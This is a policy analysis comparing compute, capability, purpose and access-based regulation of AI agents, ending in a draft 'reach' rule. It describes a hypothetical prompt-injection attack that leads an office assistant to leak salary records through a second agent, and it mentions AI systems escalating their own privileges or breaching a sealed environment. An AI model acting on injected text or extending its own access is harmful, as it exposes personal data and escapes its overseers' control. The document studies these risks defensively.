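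The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework classifies models by "critical capability levels". A model reaches the cybersecurity level if it helps attackers enough to add severe expected harm. Before launching such a model externally, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the company extended these reviews to large internal deployments. The framework therefore considers where a model is deployed, but only after the model has reached a capability level.

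Companies can also rewrite their thresholds. Anthropic's page of past versions (2026) shows that the company clarified its threshold for automated AI research in April and revised the one for novel biological and chemical weapons in May. Both changes may have been improvements, but a regulator could not safely attach legal duties to "the company's own threshold" without specifying which version applies. The February 2026 rewrite went further and separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, arguing that one company's restraint achieves little if competitors carry on. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about such constraints than to retain commitments that the company would not follow in practice.

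### Why lawmakers count operations

A law could refer directly to dangerous abilities, as the companies' policies do, but it is difficult to establish that a model has them. Under its current policy, Anthropic considers the threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if the pace of AI progress doubles and this is plausibly due largely to automation. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but added that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had done so, and that the decision required more subjective judgement than it would like.

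Outside checks have not removed the problem. METR, an evaluation organisation, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the basis for them. A regulator with legal powers could presumably demand the evidence, but METR also reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

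Training compute is far easier to establish. A developer can estimate it before training starts by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each performs per second and the training time in seconds. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second for 90 days perform about 3 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

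New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 figure. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 also required the compute to have cost more than $100 million. It separately covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model (trained to imitate it) if that training used more than $5 million of compute. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law and replaced the cost test with the $500 million revenue test. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

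### Compute as a stand-in for capability

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations. As the company's chief science officer, Kaplan knows the real figures, which outsiders usually have to estimate. A LessWrong post by backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that many of the models used "considerably less" and that the count includes reinforcement learning. California's law also counts reinforcement learning, so the company's figure is broadly comparable with the legal threshold.

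This is a serious problem for the 10^26 line. A Claude model below it is not a frontier model under California law, so Anthropic does not have to publish a transparency report for it, even if no competitor had a better model on the day of release. But a reply to backslashN's post points out that the statement covers only "most" models, so the largest ones may have used more. If Anthropic has trained even one model above the line, it still has the duties of a large frontier developer, such as publishing a safety framework. A newer company that reached the same capabilities without ever crossing 10^26 would have none of these duties.

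The EU's threshold works better than California's. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 but not California's threshold of 10^26. The statement does not establish whether any leading Claude model fell below 10^25. If one did, it could still fall into the EU category because of its capabilities, since the Act uses compute only as a presumption. California's definition of a frontier model has no alternative test based on capability.

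The mismatch between compute thresholds and capability will probably grow. To explain what a doubled rate of progress would mean, Anthropic's policy uses an illustrative baseline period in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple. If efficiency triples every year, an ability that once took *C* operations to produce takes *C*/3^*t* after *t* years, so the requirement falls tenfold in log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1, years. An ability that needed 10^26 operations (California's threshold) at the start of 2025 would then need about 10^25 (the EU's threshold) early in 2027. Meanwhile, growing budgets push more ordinary models above any fixed threshold, as the Code's chairs feared. Lawmakers can exclude those models by raising the threshold, but that would also exclude more of the highly capable models trained with less compute.

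backslashN draws a further conclusion about proposed international agreements that would verify compliance by monitoring large computing clusters. If a frontier model needs less compute than their designers assumed, a developer might train one on a cluster that nobody is watching.

Some researchers would rather measure something closer to ability. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Better algorithms lower the loss for the same compute, so loss reflects progress that a count of training operations misses. Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve in reply and calls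 loss an excellent research tool, but sees drawbacks in basing limits on it. Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, and gain many of the abilities that make them useful as agents.

### What model rules catch before deployment

Despite these faults, a model-level rule can apply before deployment, when no other rule can. Under the EU's Code, a provider runs light tests at set points during training and completes a full risk assessment before release, when there is no customer, connected mailbox or access graph to inspect. The provider can add a safeguard to the model once, whereas a regulator that waited for deployments would have to deal with thousands of them.

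A model-level rule can cover weapons advice, which needs no tools, and also theft of the model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model on private hardware without any of the provider's or customer's restrictions. The Code therefore requires signatories to encrypt unreleased weights, keep a register of every device that stores them, and isolate models so they can't copy themselves to outside systems.

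Anthropic based a release decision on model capability in November 2026. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the delay was set at six weeks and that the company wanted stronger safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The worry was about what the model could do in almost anyone's hands, so neither a rule based on declared purpose nor one based on technical reach would have prompted the delay.

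### A modest model with powerful credentials

Suppose the office assistant's vendor replaces its model with a much smaller one, trained with 10^24 operations and well behind the frontier. The new model falls below both compute lines, the Commission has little reason to designate it, and it would not count as dangerous under any company's frontier policy. But the assistant keeps the same permissions and connections, so its reach set does not change.

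The prompt injection attack on the personnel database still works if the small model can follow a short instruction, as many models far less capable than frontier models can. A weaker model may even be more vulnerable, depending on its training.

There is a case for giving highly capable models most of the attention, because they seem able to do more with the access they have. They are more likely to notice an indirect path through a second agent. They may also exploit a software flaw to get into a system they have no permission to enter, an ability that the UK AI Security Institute measures with simulated company networks. Such a model can add arrows to the access graph, so an auditor who looks only at permissions will probably underestimate what it can reach. But focusing on capable models would still miss the small model, which needs no such skill because an administrator has already granted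 every permission on the path.

Gardhouse and colleagues call the underlying problem artifact-centric governance. They argue that rules built around discrete models or systems will likely miss risks that arise when people deploy agents in real settings. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. In a second round, with better models and oversight tools, the agent did much better at Anthropic's own offices. The same system then went to the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. One system can therefore behave very differently in two places, though the difference here was probably due more to the people dealing with it than to its access. Access does affect the size of the loss, since an agent that could approve payments for the whole newspaper might have lost far more with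 the same poor judgement.

The provider of a general-purpose model can't do much about that because it doesn't control the newspaper's accounts. The EU's model rules, the two state laws and the company policies place duties on the model's developer. None of them requires a customer to review an agent's permissions, even when switching the agent to a more capable model.

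## Official guidance that limits AI agents by the access they have

Official guidance asks customers to control an agent's permissions. The most detailed example is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency responsible for digital technology. IMDA published the framework in January 2026 and version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, including those that buy them from vendors. It is not law, and IMDA mostly phrases its recommendations as things organisations "should consider".

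### How Singapore's framework assesses risk

IMDA advises organisations to estimate how likely an agent is to fail and how much harm a failure would do. Five factors affect the harm:

- the domain and use case, including how much error they tolerate
- access to sensitive data, especially if the agent can store it between sessions
- access to external systems
- the scope of the agent's actions, such as whether it can write as well as read
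- how easily somebody can reverse those actions

Another five factors affect the likelihood: the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task, its access to external systems, whether an outside party supplies or operates it, and the complexity of the whole system. External systems appear in both lists because an agent can leak data to them and they can expose the agent to prompt injection.

IMDA still considers purpose as part of the use case. It contrasts an agent that executes financial transactions with one that summarises internal meetings, where mistakes do less damage. The office assistant would look fairly safe on that factor alone, but risky on most of the others, because it reads personal data, receives text from strangers, runs code and calls a second agent. It also emails outsiders, which is IMDA's example of an action that is hard to reverse.

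Access is one of the factors in the framework's risk assessment, but the framework has no formula for combining the factors and no legal tiers based on them. Each organisation decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

Companies can still create their own tiers. The drug company MSD sorts agents into five levels based partly on their permissions and the data they can access, and requires a more thorough review for higher levels. By default, MSD also limits agents that come with a vendor's software to that vendor's products.

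Dayos, which sells business automation, sorted its internal IT requests by how severe and how reversible a mistake would be, and by whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60 per cent of requests without an engineer and needs an engineer's approval for another 30 per cent. It does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include changes to security settings and permissions. The requests it handles without an engineer include access requests, on the grounds that Dayos can correct any error without lasting damage. This seems too optimistic, because Dayos can withdraw access that its agent granted by mistake but cannot undo what somebody read in the meantime.

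### Permissions and identity

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space (the actions its tools and permissions allow) from its autonomy (how freely it decides what to do). An organisation can restrict either. IMDA recommends least privilege for tools and data. For example, a coding assistant that already has current software documentation may not need a web search tool. Least privilege is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer through its screen and browser, because a single tool lets them do almost anything a person could do on that computer.

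IMDA prefers access controls to instructions in a prompt. An access control can stop an agent from calling a tool, or let it read but not write. If an organisation has to rely on a weaker limit, IMDA recommends extra monitoring or human review.

The framework also advises against building one all-powerful agent and suggests several with narrow roles instead. This reduces each agent's permissions, but it reduces reach only if the organisation also restricts what the agents can request from each other. IMDA recommends that agents communicate through structured function calls rather than free text, and that they share little memory. The ticketing agent could then offer the office assistant a function that returns only a ticket's status.

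Each agent should have a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically, and a person, department or supervising agent should be accountable for it. A central register should list every agent's identity and permissions. Authorisations should be narrow, temporary and non-transferable. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

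That last rule would protect the salaries in the office assistant example only if it applied across both agents. Suppose an ordinary employee who is not allowed to read the personnel database uses the assistant. The ticketing agent can look up a salary if it answers under its own permissions, but has to refuse if it acts on the employee's behalf. IMDA recommends recording the capacity in which an agent acts, but concedes that current identity systems work poorly when agents serve several users with different permissions or create further agents. The rule would not protect the salaries if the user were a personnel manager with legitimate access to them.

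IMDA recommends finding indirect routes through taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data can move through a system's workflows. This map resembles an access graph, and some tools can compute parts of an access graph from a system's configuration.

IMDA mainly recommends tests and logs as evidence. It advises organisations to check that an agent calls the right tools with the right permissions, and to try forbidden actions to see whether the restrictions work. In one case study, the consultancy Knovel tested an agent at the property company City Developments Limited across seven user accounts and four business areas. Testers logged in with restricted accounts and asked increasingly indirect questions about information those accounts could not access, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue. They then compared the answers with those authorised users received.

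After deployment, organisations should keep logs that nobody can delete, and they should define which changes, including changes to tools, trigger a new review. These measures would cover the administrator who connects the office assistant to the ticketing agent, whom the laws on model capability do not cover.

### Spain's rule of 2

Spain's data protection authority, the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), offers a simpler test. It appears in the AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), which the authority published on 18 February, according to A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026). The "rule of 2" concerns three properties of an agent:

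1. It processes input that may contain an attack.
2. It can access sensitive information.
3. It can act automatically.

An agent with all three "should not be allowed". An agent with two may be manageable, but each pair comes with a condition:

- With properties 1 and 2, the organisation must prevent any automatic action that has an effect inside or outside the organisation, unless a person supervises it.
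- With properties 2 and 3, the organisation must guarantee the integrity and security of the information that the agent processes.
- With properties 1 and 3, the agent must have no access to sensitive information or personal data.

The AEPD traces the rule to a 2021 security guideline for browsers and cites the documentation of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome. Under Chromium's version, programmers should combine no more than two of three things: untrusted input, a programming language prone to memory errors, and high privileges. Several authors later adapted the rule to AI agents, and the AEPD cites Meta's version as an example. The agent version splits high privileges into access to sensitive data and the ability to act, and it drops the programming language. Dropping it makes sense if the language model is itself the unsafe component, since the model can mistake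 almost any text for an instruction.

### The rule of 2 applied to the office assistant

The office assistant has all three properties. Anyone can email it, its mailbox contains personal data, and it can send replies without asking. Under the rule, the customer should not run it in this configuration, even after cutting the connection to the ticketing agent. The AEPD explains the rule with nearly the same case, an agent that answers email automatically.

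The customer could remove any one of the three properties. Accepting email only from trusted senders would make the assistant much less useful, and a trusted colleague could still forward an attacker's message. Removing access to sensitive information is hardly possible, because the emails themselves are sensitive. That leaves human approval, which has to cover more than outgoing email because the AEPD also counts changing the agent's long-term memory and copying sensitive information to other parts of the organisation as actions. The assistant would probably also need approval to write to the recordings folder.

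Approval also works only if reviewers read the requests. IMDA warns that reviewers tire of alerts and come to trust the system too much, and suggests measuring how often they reject an action and how long they take. A reviewer who approves every email within two seconds formally complies with the rule without reviewing the emails.

An auditor can also get the wrong answer by applying the rule to each agent separately. Suppose the customer removes the assistant's access to the recordings and gives it a new mailbox that holds only public enquiries. The assistant still receives untrusted input and acts automatically, but it appears to pass because it has no direct permission on sensitive data. The ticketing agent can read the personnel database and act, but it appears to pass because it accepts requests only from internal systems. Together they can still send a salary record to a stranger, so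 the auditor should check for sensitive data in the assistant's reach, *R*(*a*), and not only in its permissions, *P*(*a*). The AEPD partly addresses this by advising organisations not to delegate privileges between agents except in predefined flows.

### Access under data protection law

The AEPD's guide is not binding in itself and presents its measures as ones organisations could adopt. But the AEPD enforces the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in Spain, and Article 24 of the GDPR legally requires whoever controls the processing of personal data to take appropriate measures and be able to demonstrate compliance. Which measures are appropriate depends on the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and on the risks to people.

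According to the AEPD, adding an agent changes at least the nature of the processing, so the organisation must assess the risks again. Whether it must also carry out a full data protection impact assessment depends on the processing and the type of agent. Access influences the risk assessment and the safeguards, but no fixed level of access puts an agent in a higher legal class.

The GDPR also limits access by purpose, since organisations may process only the personal data that a purpose requires. The AEPD applies this rule to each step an agent takes. When an agent answers an email, the step that checks the writing does not need the recipient's name, while the step that sends the message needs the name but not an analysis of the content. A narrow purpose therefore requires narrow access under the GDPR, whereas under the AI Act's high-risk test a provider can declare a narrow purpose and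 leave the agent's access wide.

The AEPD expects organisations to define which services and data stores an agent can access for each use, and to guarantee that these restrictions work. As evidence, it suggests records of the sources an agent consulted, checks that the system's data flows match the declared ones, and repeatable tests against a known correct result. It also argues that organisations that automate their processing should automate the auditing to at least the same degree.

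On 27 October 2026, according to Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026), the AEPD published *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, its advice for individual users. It advises them to grant the least access they can, such as reading one folder rather than managing a whole account, and to review the connections regularly and whenever the assistant gains new functions. It also advises against permanent "always allow" permissions unless users really need them.

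The October advice restates the rule of 2 more permissively. Users should avoid combining content from strangers, private information and the power to act, unless they confirm every outward action first. This is mostly consistent with the February guide, which treats a similar configuration as manageable under human supervision. But the guide also covers actions inside an organisation, so an assistant that asked before sending email but rewrote internal files without asking could satisfy the October advice and still break the February rule.

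The AEPD agrees with IMDA that limits written in a prompt do not replace permissions and confirmations. It adds that no measure completely removes the risk of hidden instructions, and that the best protection is to limit what a deceived agent can do.

The October advice is not binding either. Hennis (2026), in *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques*, reports that it tells employees to use only assistants their organisation has authorised, and not to connect work email to personal AI accounts. The advice also lists features providers should offer, including understandable permissions, an activity history and an immediate stop. Hennis treats the list as questions for vendors. An organisation could use the activity history to see what an agent has accessed, but not what else it could access.

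### Access as a duty under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, access is mainly something a provider must control once a system is already high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Nannini and colleagues infer that any technical standard implementing Article 15(4) for tool-using systems must deal with privileges in the system's architecture. They cite that paragraph for cybersecurity, but in the Act's 2024 text Article 15(5) covers outside attackers, while 15(4) covers errors and feedback loops. The citation error does not weaken their argument, because a prompt injection can override any limit that depends on the model following instructions.

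Nannini and colleagues therefore want providers to minimise an agent's privileges through controls outside the generative model. In the office assistant, a separate component could check each request against a list of permitted operations before passing it to the ticketing agent. In one of IMDA's case studies, the developer Terminal 3 goes further by keeping salaries and bank details in a protected hardware environment and giving its payroll agent only reference numbers, so the model has no salary figures to reveal. A prompt injection could still make the agent request a wrong payment, but the hardware is supposed to block any payment outside the limits that a personnel director has set.

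Article 15 is binding, but how much privilege control it requires is still open to interpretation. The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, was a confidential working draft in early 2026, and Nannini and colleagues present their claims as inferences from the Act, not as reports of the draft's wording. They do note that the draft identifies open-ended code execution as a risk, which would be relevant to an assistant that can run code under a cloud service account. The provider must show compliance in its technical documentation and conformity assessment. None of this applies to the office assistant unless it is classed as high-risk, whatever it can access. The GDPR's security duties still apply to the personal data it handles.

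The inventory that Nannini and colleagues recommend is useful for any agent, not only a high-risk one. They argue that an agent's legal position depends on its domain, its external actions and the people whose rights it affects. For the office assistant, the inventory might begin like this:

| External action | Connected systems | Data | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and sends email | Mailbox | Correspondence and attachments | Employees, customers and other correspondents |
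| Runs code | Cloud service account, recordings folder | Recorded meetings | Meeting participants |
| Asks about support tickets | Ticketing agent, personnel database | Tickets and salary records | All employees |

The vendor could fill in most of the first row, but probably not the third, because only the customer knows about the ticketing agent and its access to the database. Nannini and colleagues assign the inventory to the provider, but the deployer would have to complete it for a configurable agent. Whoever completes it must also decide whether to list what the agent normally does or everything it can do. An inventory of normal use would omit the salary records, since nobody intends the assistant to retrieve them. The inventory is only a declaration until somebody compares it with the system's permissions and logs.

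Nannini and colleagues also describe finance agents that match invoices with orders and trigger payments through a bank's software interface. Such an agent becomes high-risk under the AI Act if it assesses people's creditworthiness, but not merely because it can pay invoices.

### Financial regulation and the power to move money

In British financial regulation, whether an agent's maker needs a licence may depend on what the agent can do for customers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Our approach to Agentic AI* on 24 November 2026, setting out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the FCA worries mainly about agents that go beyond giving information to make transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or invest.

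The FCA's expectations are guidance, but the licensing requirement behind them is law. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a business that carries on a regulated activity in Britain without authorisation or an exemption commits a criminal offence. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, reports the FCA's warning that companies do not avoid the need for authorisation by calling themselves technology providers.

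Adding a tool can also change a product's legal position. According to Albu, the FCA expects some agents to need authorisation at launch and others to come under regulation as they evolve. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) likewise links this change to systems gaining the ability to borrow, pay or invest for consumers. For example, the maker of a budgeting assistant that only explains how loans work might not need authorisation, but might need it after adding a tool that arranges loans.

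The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 set stricter entry requirements for services that initiate payments than for services that show customers consolidated information from their payment accounts. This is fairly close to a rule that distinguishes write access from read access.

But whether a company needs a licence still depends on the service it provides rather than everything its software could technically do. If a budgeting agent holds credentials that would allow payments but its maker offers only account information, the extra permission gives the agent more access but doesn't clearly make its maker a payment business. A company that lets an internal assistant pay the company's own invoices would probably not need a licence, because it provides no payment service to anyone else.

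Authorised firms also have to control what their agents do. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reports that the FCA wants agents to have clear limits that protect consumers. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and testing programmes. The examples create no new legal duties, but supervisors will probably compare firms with them. According to Albu, firms must identify which of an agent's activities need authorisation and consider operational resilience. A firm could use a list of the agent's tools to support its judgement about which activities need authorisation, and the FCA could reasonably ask for proof that the list is complete.

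## The same deployments classified under all three rules

None of the laws above sets a legal tier by reach, so comparing the three approaches on real cases requires drafting a reach rule specific enough to apply. The draft below borrows from PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, which binds businesses that handle card data. WithPCI's *Scope of PCI DSS Requirements* reproduces the relevant passage, which covers every component that stores, processes or transmits card data, and any component with "unrestricted connectivity" to one that does. An office printer on the same open network as the card database is therefore in scope, regardless of its purpose.

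### A draft reach rule

The deployer would apply the rule, because it controls the settings. A deployment has "elevated reach" if its reach set, *R*(*a*), meets any of these conditions:

- **Read and send:** it can read a listed record and send data outside the organisation. Listed records are organised files about people, such as personnel, customer or patient files, and passwords or other credentials.
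- **Change:** it can alter a listed control. Listed controls are user accounts and permissions, live production systems, backups and security logs.
- **Pay:** it can move money or sign contracts worth more than a set amount, say €1,000 a day.

Permissions are on the list because a system that can change them can extend its own reach. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) gives the example of an AI system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials, which lets it allocate resources to itself or escalate its own privileges.

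The draft does not count a person's own mailbox as a listed record, because otherwise nearly every email assistant would have elevated reach. This makes the draft more lenient than Spain's rule of 2, and a stranger might still extract a mailbox's contents from an assistant that the draft does not classify as having elevated reach.

An indirect path, such as the office assistant's route to the personnel database through the ticketing agent, counts the same as a direct permission. A path stops counting only if something outside any model blocks it, such as a fixed filter or a person who must approve each specific action. A stored copy of a listed record is also a listed record. If the deployer can't find out what an intermediary can do, perhaps because another company runs it, the deployer must assume that the path exists. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Guidance PCI DSS Scoping and Segmentation*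 similarly advises businesses to assume that everything is in scope until verified otherwise.

The deployer must reclassify before any change that could add a listed resource and operation to the reach set, such as a new tool, a wider role, a new link between agents or the removal of an approval step. Another team may make that change, so the duty has to fall on the whole organisation. A yearly check would find changes that people missed. Under PCI DSS, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, businesses likewise confirm their scope at least every 12 months and when there is a significant change. Replacing the model would not trigger reclassification because it changes no permissions, but it would be a good reason to repeat any tests.

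### The four deployments

The office assistant is the one described earlier, still connected to the ticketing agent. The CV ranker is a web page where a recruiter pastes in applications and gets back a ranking; it has no tools and stores nothing. The frontier model runs in a sealed research environment with no outside network, and researchers read its answers on a screen. The last deployment is a small open model, which anyone can download. A retailer's IT team uses it to reset passwords and restart servers, and has given it an account with full administrator rights.

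| Deployment | Purpose | Capability | Reach | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | Not high-risk | Duties for the model's provider at most | Elevated | Purpose and capability miss the personnel records |
| CV ranker | High-risk | No extra duties if the model is modest | Not elevated | Capability and reach miss unfair rankings |
| Sealed frontier model | Probably exempt as research | Strictest tier | Not elevated | Capability overstates what the system can do; reach misses theft and dangerous advice |
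| Small open model with administrator rights | Not high-risk | Below every threshold | Elevated | Purpose and capability miss the control over accounts |

Under the purpose rule, the office assistant's classification depends on how the vendor describes it. The vendor's documents mention only meetings and email, and Nannini and colleagues note that an agent for summarising meeting notes has only transparency duties under the AI Act. If the vendor advertised the assistant for any office task, the Commission's draft guidelines would make it high-risk. Smith (2026) calls this clarification in the guidelines consequential in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*.

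Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, argued the opposite a month before the Commission's draft appeared. They point out that Article 25(1)(c), the rule for customers who give a system a high-risk purpose, would be obsolete if every general-purpose system were high-risk from the start. Under the draft, the article would still apply in some cases, because providers can exclude high-risk uses. But on either reading, the customer's configuration doesn't affect the classification. A broadly advertised assistant with no connections could be subject to the full set of duties, while a narrowly advertised one that can reach the personnel database is subject to almost none.

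The CV ranker is the strongest case for the purpose rule. It can reach little more than the text pasted into it, yet it can rank every applicant with a foreign degree last.

The AI Act exempts the sealed model if it was developed and put into service solely for scientific research. If the developer also sells the model, the model-level duties apply. Some of them make sense even for the sealed deployment, because a thief could copy the weights, or a researcher could read instructions for a weapon off the screen and take them outside. The reach rule covers neither danger, since both depend on what people do. It is a better guide to what the system itself can do, which is very little. *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation* (Faroldi, 2026) argues that conventional risk assessment still works for agents in closed environments, where an evaluator can estimate how often the agent will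 break defined constraints. All of this assumes that the seal holds. A very capable model may find a flaw in it, so more capable models require stronger evidence that the seal is secure.

The small open model is well below the compute thresholds. A common rule of thumb for training compute is six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 3 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens would need 6 × (3 × 10^9) × 10^12, or about 2 × 10^22 operations. That is below even the 10^23 that, according to Hacker and Holweg, the Commission uses as an indicative minimum for calling a model general-purpose. Nannini and colleagues list IT operations as high-risk only in critical infrastructure, which presumably excludes a retailer's servers.

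Hacker and Holweg describe a similar gap, using the example of a coding agent that writes, tests and installs security updates on laptops worldwide. An error in one update could disable many computers. Yet the agent matches none of the Act's high-risk categories, and if its builder uses a small enough model, the model rules don't apply either.

### Objections to reach as a trigger

One objection to a reach rule is that a browser or a code runner can reach almost everything, so the rule would cover almost every agent. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,000 tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Over 16 months, "action" tools, which directly modify something outside the model, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of usage. Most action tools support medium-stakes tasks such as editing files. A rule triggered by any action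 tool would soon cover most agents and give a regulator very little information.

The draft avoids much of this by counting specific resources rather than tools. A code runner on an empty, isolated machine reaches nothing on the list, while the same code runner under an administrator's account reaches nearly all of it. Stix and colleagues make the same point about permissions, which can limit what a system does with a tool it needs.

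Browsers are harder to classify, because even one that can only open pages can send data out. An agent can put a customer's details into the address of a page it requests. A customer service agent that reads order histories and searches the open web would therefore have elevated reach. That seems right, since an attacker could exploit this, but the same rule will cover many ordinary deployments. A company can avoid the elevated classification by restricting the browser to a fixed list of trusted sites.

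The CV ranker can make unfair decisions without any special access, and a reach rule can't address this well. Lawmakers could add "decides about a person" to the list of operations, but that would make it a purpose rule, so reach can't replace purpose in employment, lending or education.

Firms might also split a system into parts, but this works less well against a reach rule than against most others, because the reach set follows requests from one part to the next. Suppose a company gives one agent the customer database and another the power to send email, and lets them share only a folder. The first agent copies records into the folder, and the second reads them. The second agent still has elevated reach, because the copies are listed records. By contrast, Nugteren points out in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that the Commission's test for linked agents misses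 risks between agents under separate control, where no single configuration has a high-risk purpose.

Some combinations of models do not appear in an access graph. Nugteren cites an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B produced vulnerable software in 43 per cent of cases when combined, against under 3 per cent when used separately. The experiment was about misuse, in which somebody divides a harmful task between models, although Nugteren presents it as a risk of interacting agents. Somebody misusing models this way can copy text from one to the other by hand, and no rule about a deployment's permissions would prevent that.

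Inventories are costly, and a complete access graph would show an attacker how to get in. Both problems shrink if the deployer records only the paths that lead to listed resources and keeps the record on its own premises. It could tell the regulator which conditions it meets without naming servers or accounts. An inspector could examine the details on site; Gardhouse and colleagues report that market surveillance authorities can already make unannounced inspections. But there will be few inspectors. Germany's draft law proposed 100 full-time posts for its national body, which will have plenty of other work. Most classifications would go unchecked for years, so the rule would depend heavily on penalties for false ones that are found.

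An agent's past use of its permissions is a poor guide to what an attack would use, because in a prompt injection the outsider chooses the path and is quite likely to choose one the agent has never taken. This weakens the last objection, that a permission left unused for five years may do no harm and that a rule which ignores this treats a possibility as a danger. An organisation also loses little by removing a permission nobody uses, and doing so would take the deployment out of the elevated class. The objection is stronger for access that an organisation rarely needs but can't do without, such as restoring a backup after a failure. The organisation could grant that permission for an hour when the need arises.

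### Medical devices and export lists

US medical-device law has relied on purpose for decades. A product is a device if its maker intends it for uses such as diagnosing or treating disease, and the Food and Drug Administration infers that intent from labels, advertising and other circumstances. Since 2021 its regulation has stated that a firm's knowledge of how customers use a product is not enough by itself to establish a new intended use. The law therefore doesn't cover every tablet computer that a doctor uses, but a maker can also avoid the rules by selling much the same product without medical claims.

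European courts have accepted a similar result. Hacker and Holweg cite rulings by the EU's Court of Justice and Germany's Federal Court of Justice that make the manufacturer's stated purpose decisive. The German court added that the statement must be unambiguous and not arbitrary, and that a non-medical use must be plausible. A plausibility test would be useful for AI agents too, since the claim that a product is only for summarising meetings is implausible if it comes with a ready-made connection to the payroll system.

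Export control lists mostly use technical parameters, which a seller can't change by describing a product differently. But sellers can design products to stay within the limits. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of data transfer between chips. Nvidia then sold a version for China, the A800, with slower connections and much the same processing power, and a year later the government dropped the connection-speed test. Fixed parameters can also cover too much as technology improves. In 1999 the limit on computer performance restricted exports of an ordinary desktop, Apple's Power Mac G4, to some countries until the government raised the limit.

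The draft reach rule has one such number, the €1,000 payment limit, and companies would certainly build agents capped at €999. Its other conditions name kinds of access, which are harder to design around without giving up the access itself. Under export law, exporters may also need a licence for an unlisted item if they know the buyer will use it for certain weapons.

### Reach as a presumption

Several authors have proposed steps in this direction. Nugteren discusses the "Risk Jump" of Yousefi, Billi and Rotolo (2025), which would treat a highly autonomous system as high-risk in any domain. Nugteren would also consider whether an agent can act without a prompt and how broad and sensitive its tools are, since an agent that queries a search engine differs from one with access to financial systems. Hacker and Holweg weigh a separate regime for widely used "base agents" and recommend a "traffic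 light" system that would require more authorisation for riskier tasks.

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), intended for companies' internal use, scores agents on twelve dimensions, including system reach, data sensitivity and control over other agents. The lowest level of system reach covers agents connected to a single internal system. The retailer's agent might therefore score low on system reach if it connected only to the directory of user accounts, even though that directory controls access to everything else. Tracing what an agent can reach through each system is a better measure than counting the systems it connects to.

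The following analysis combines reach and purpose in a way that none of these proposals quite does. Elevated reach would create a presumption of higher risk, much as training a model with more than 10^25 operations creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities under the AI Act. The deployer would then have security duties whatever the system is for. It would have to record the paths to listed resources, enforce limits outside the model, keep logs and produce evidence that the limits work. It could rebut the presumption with facts about the access, for example that the database contains only invented test records, but not by pointing to the declared purpose.

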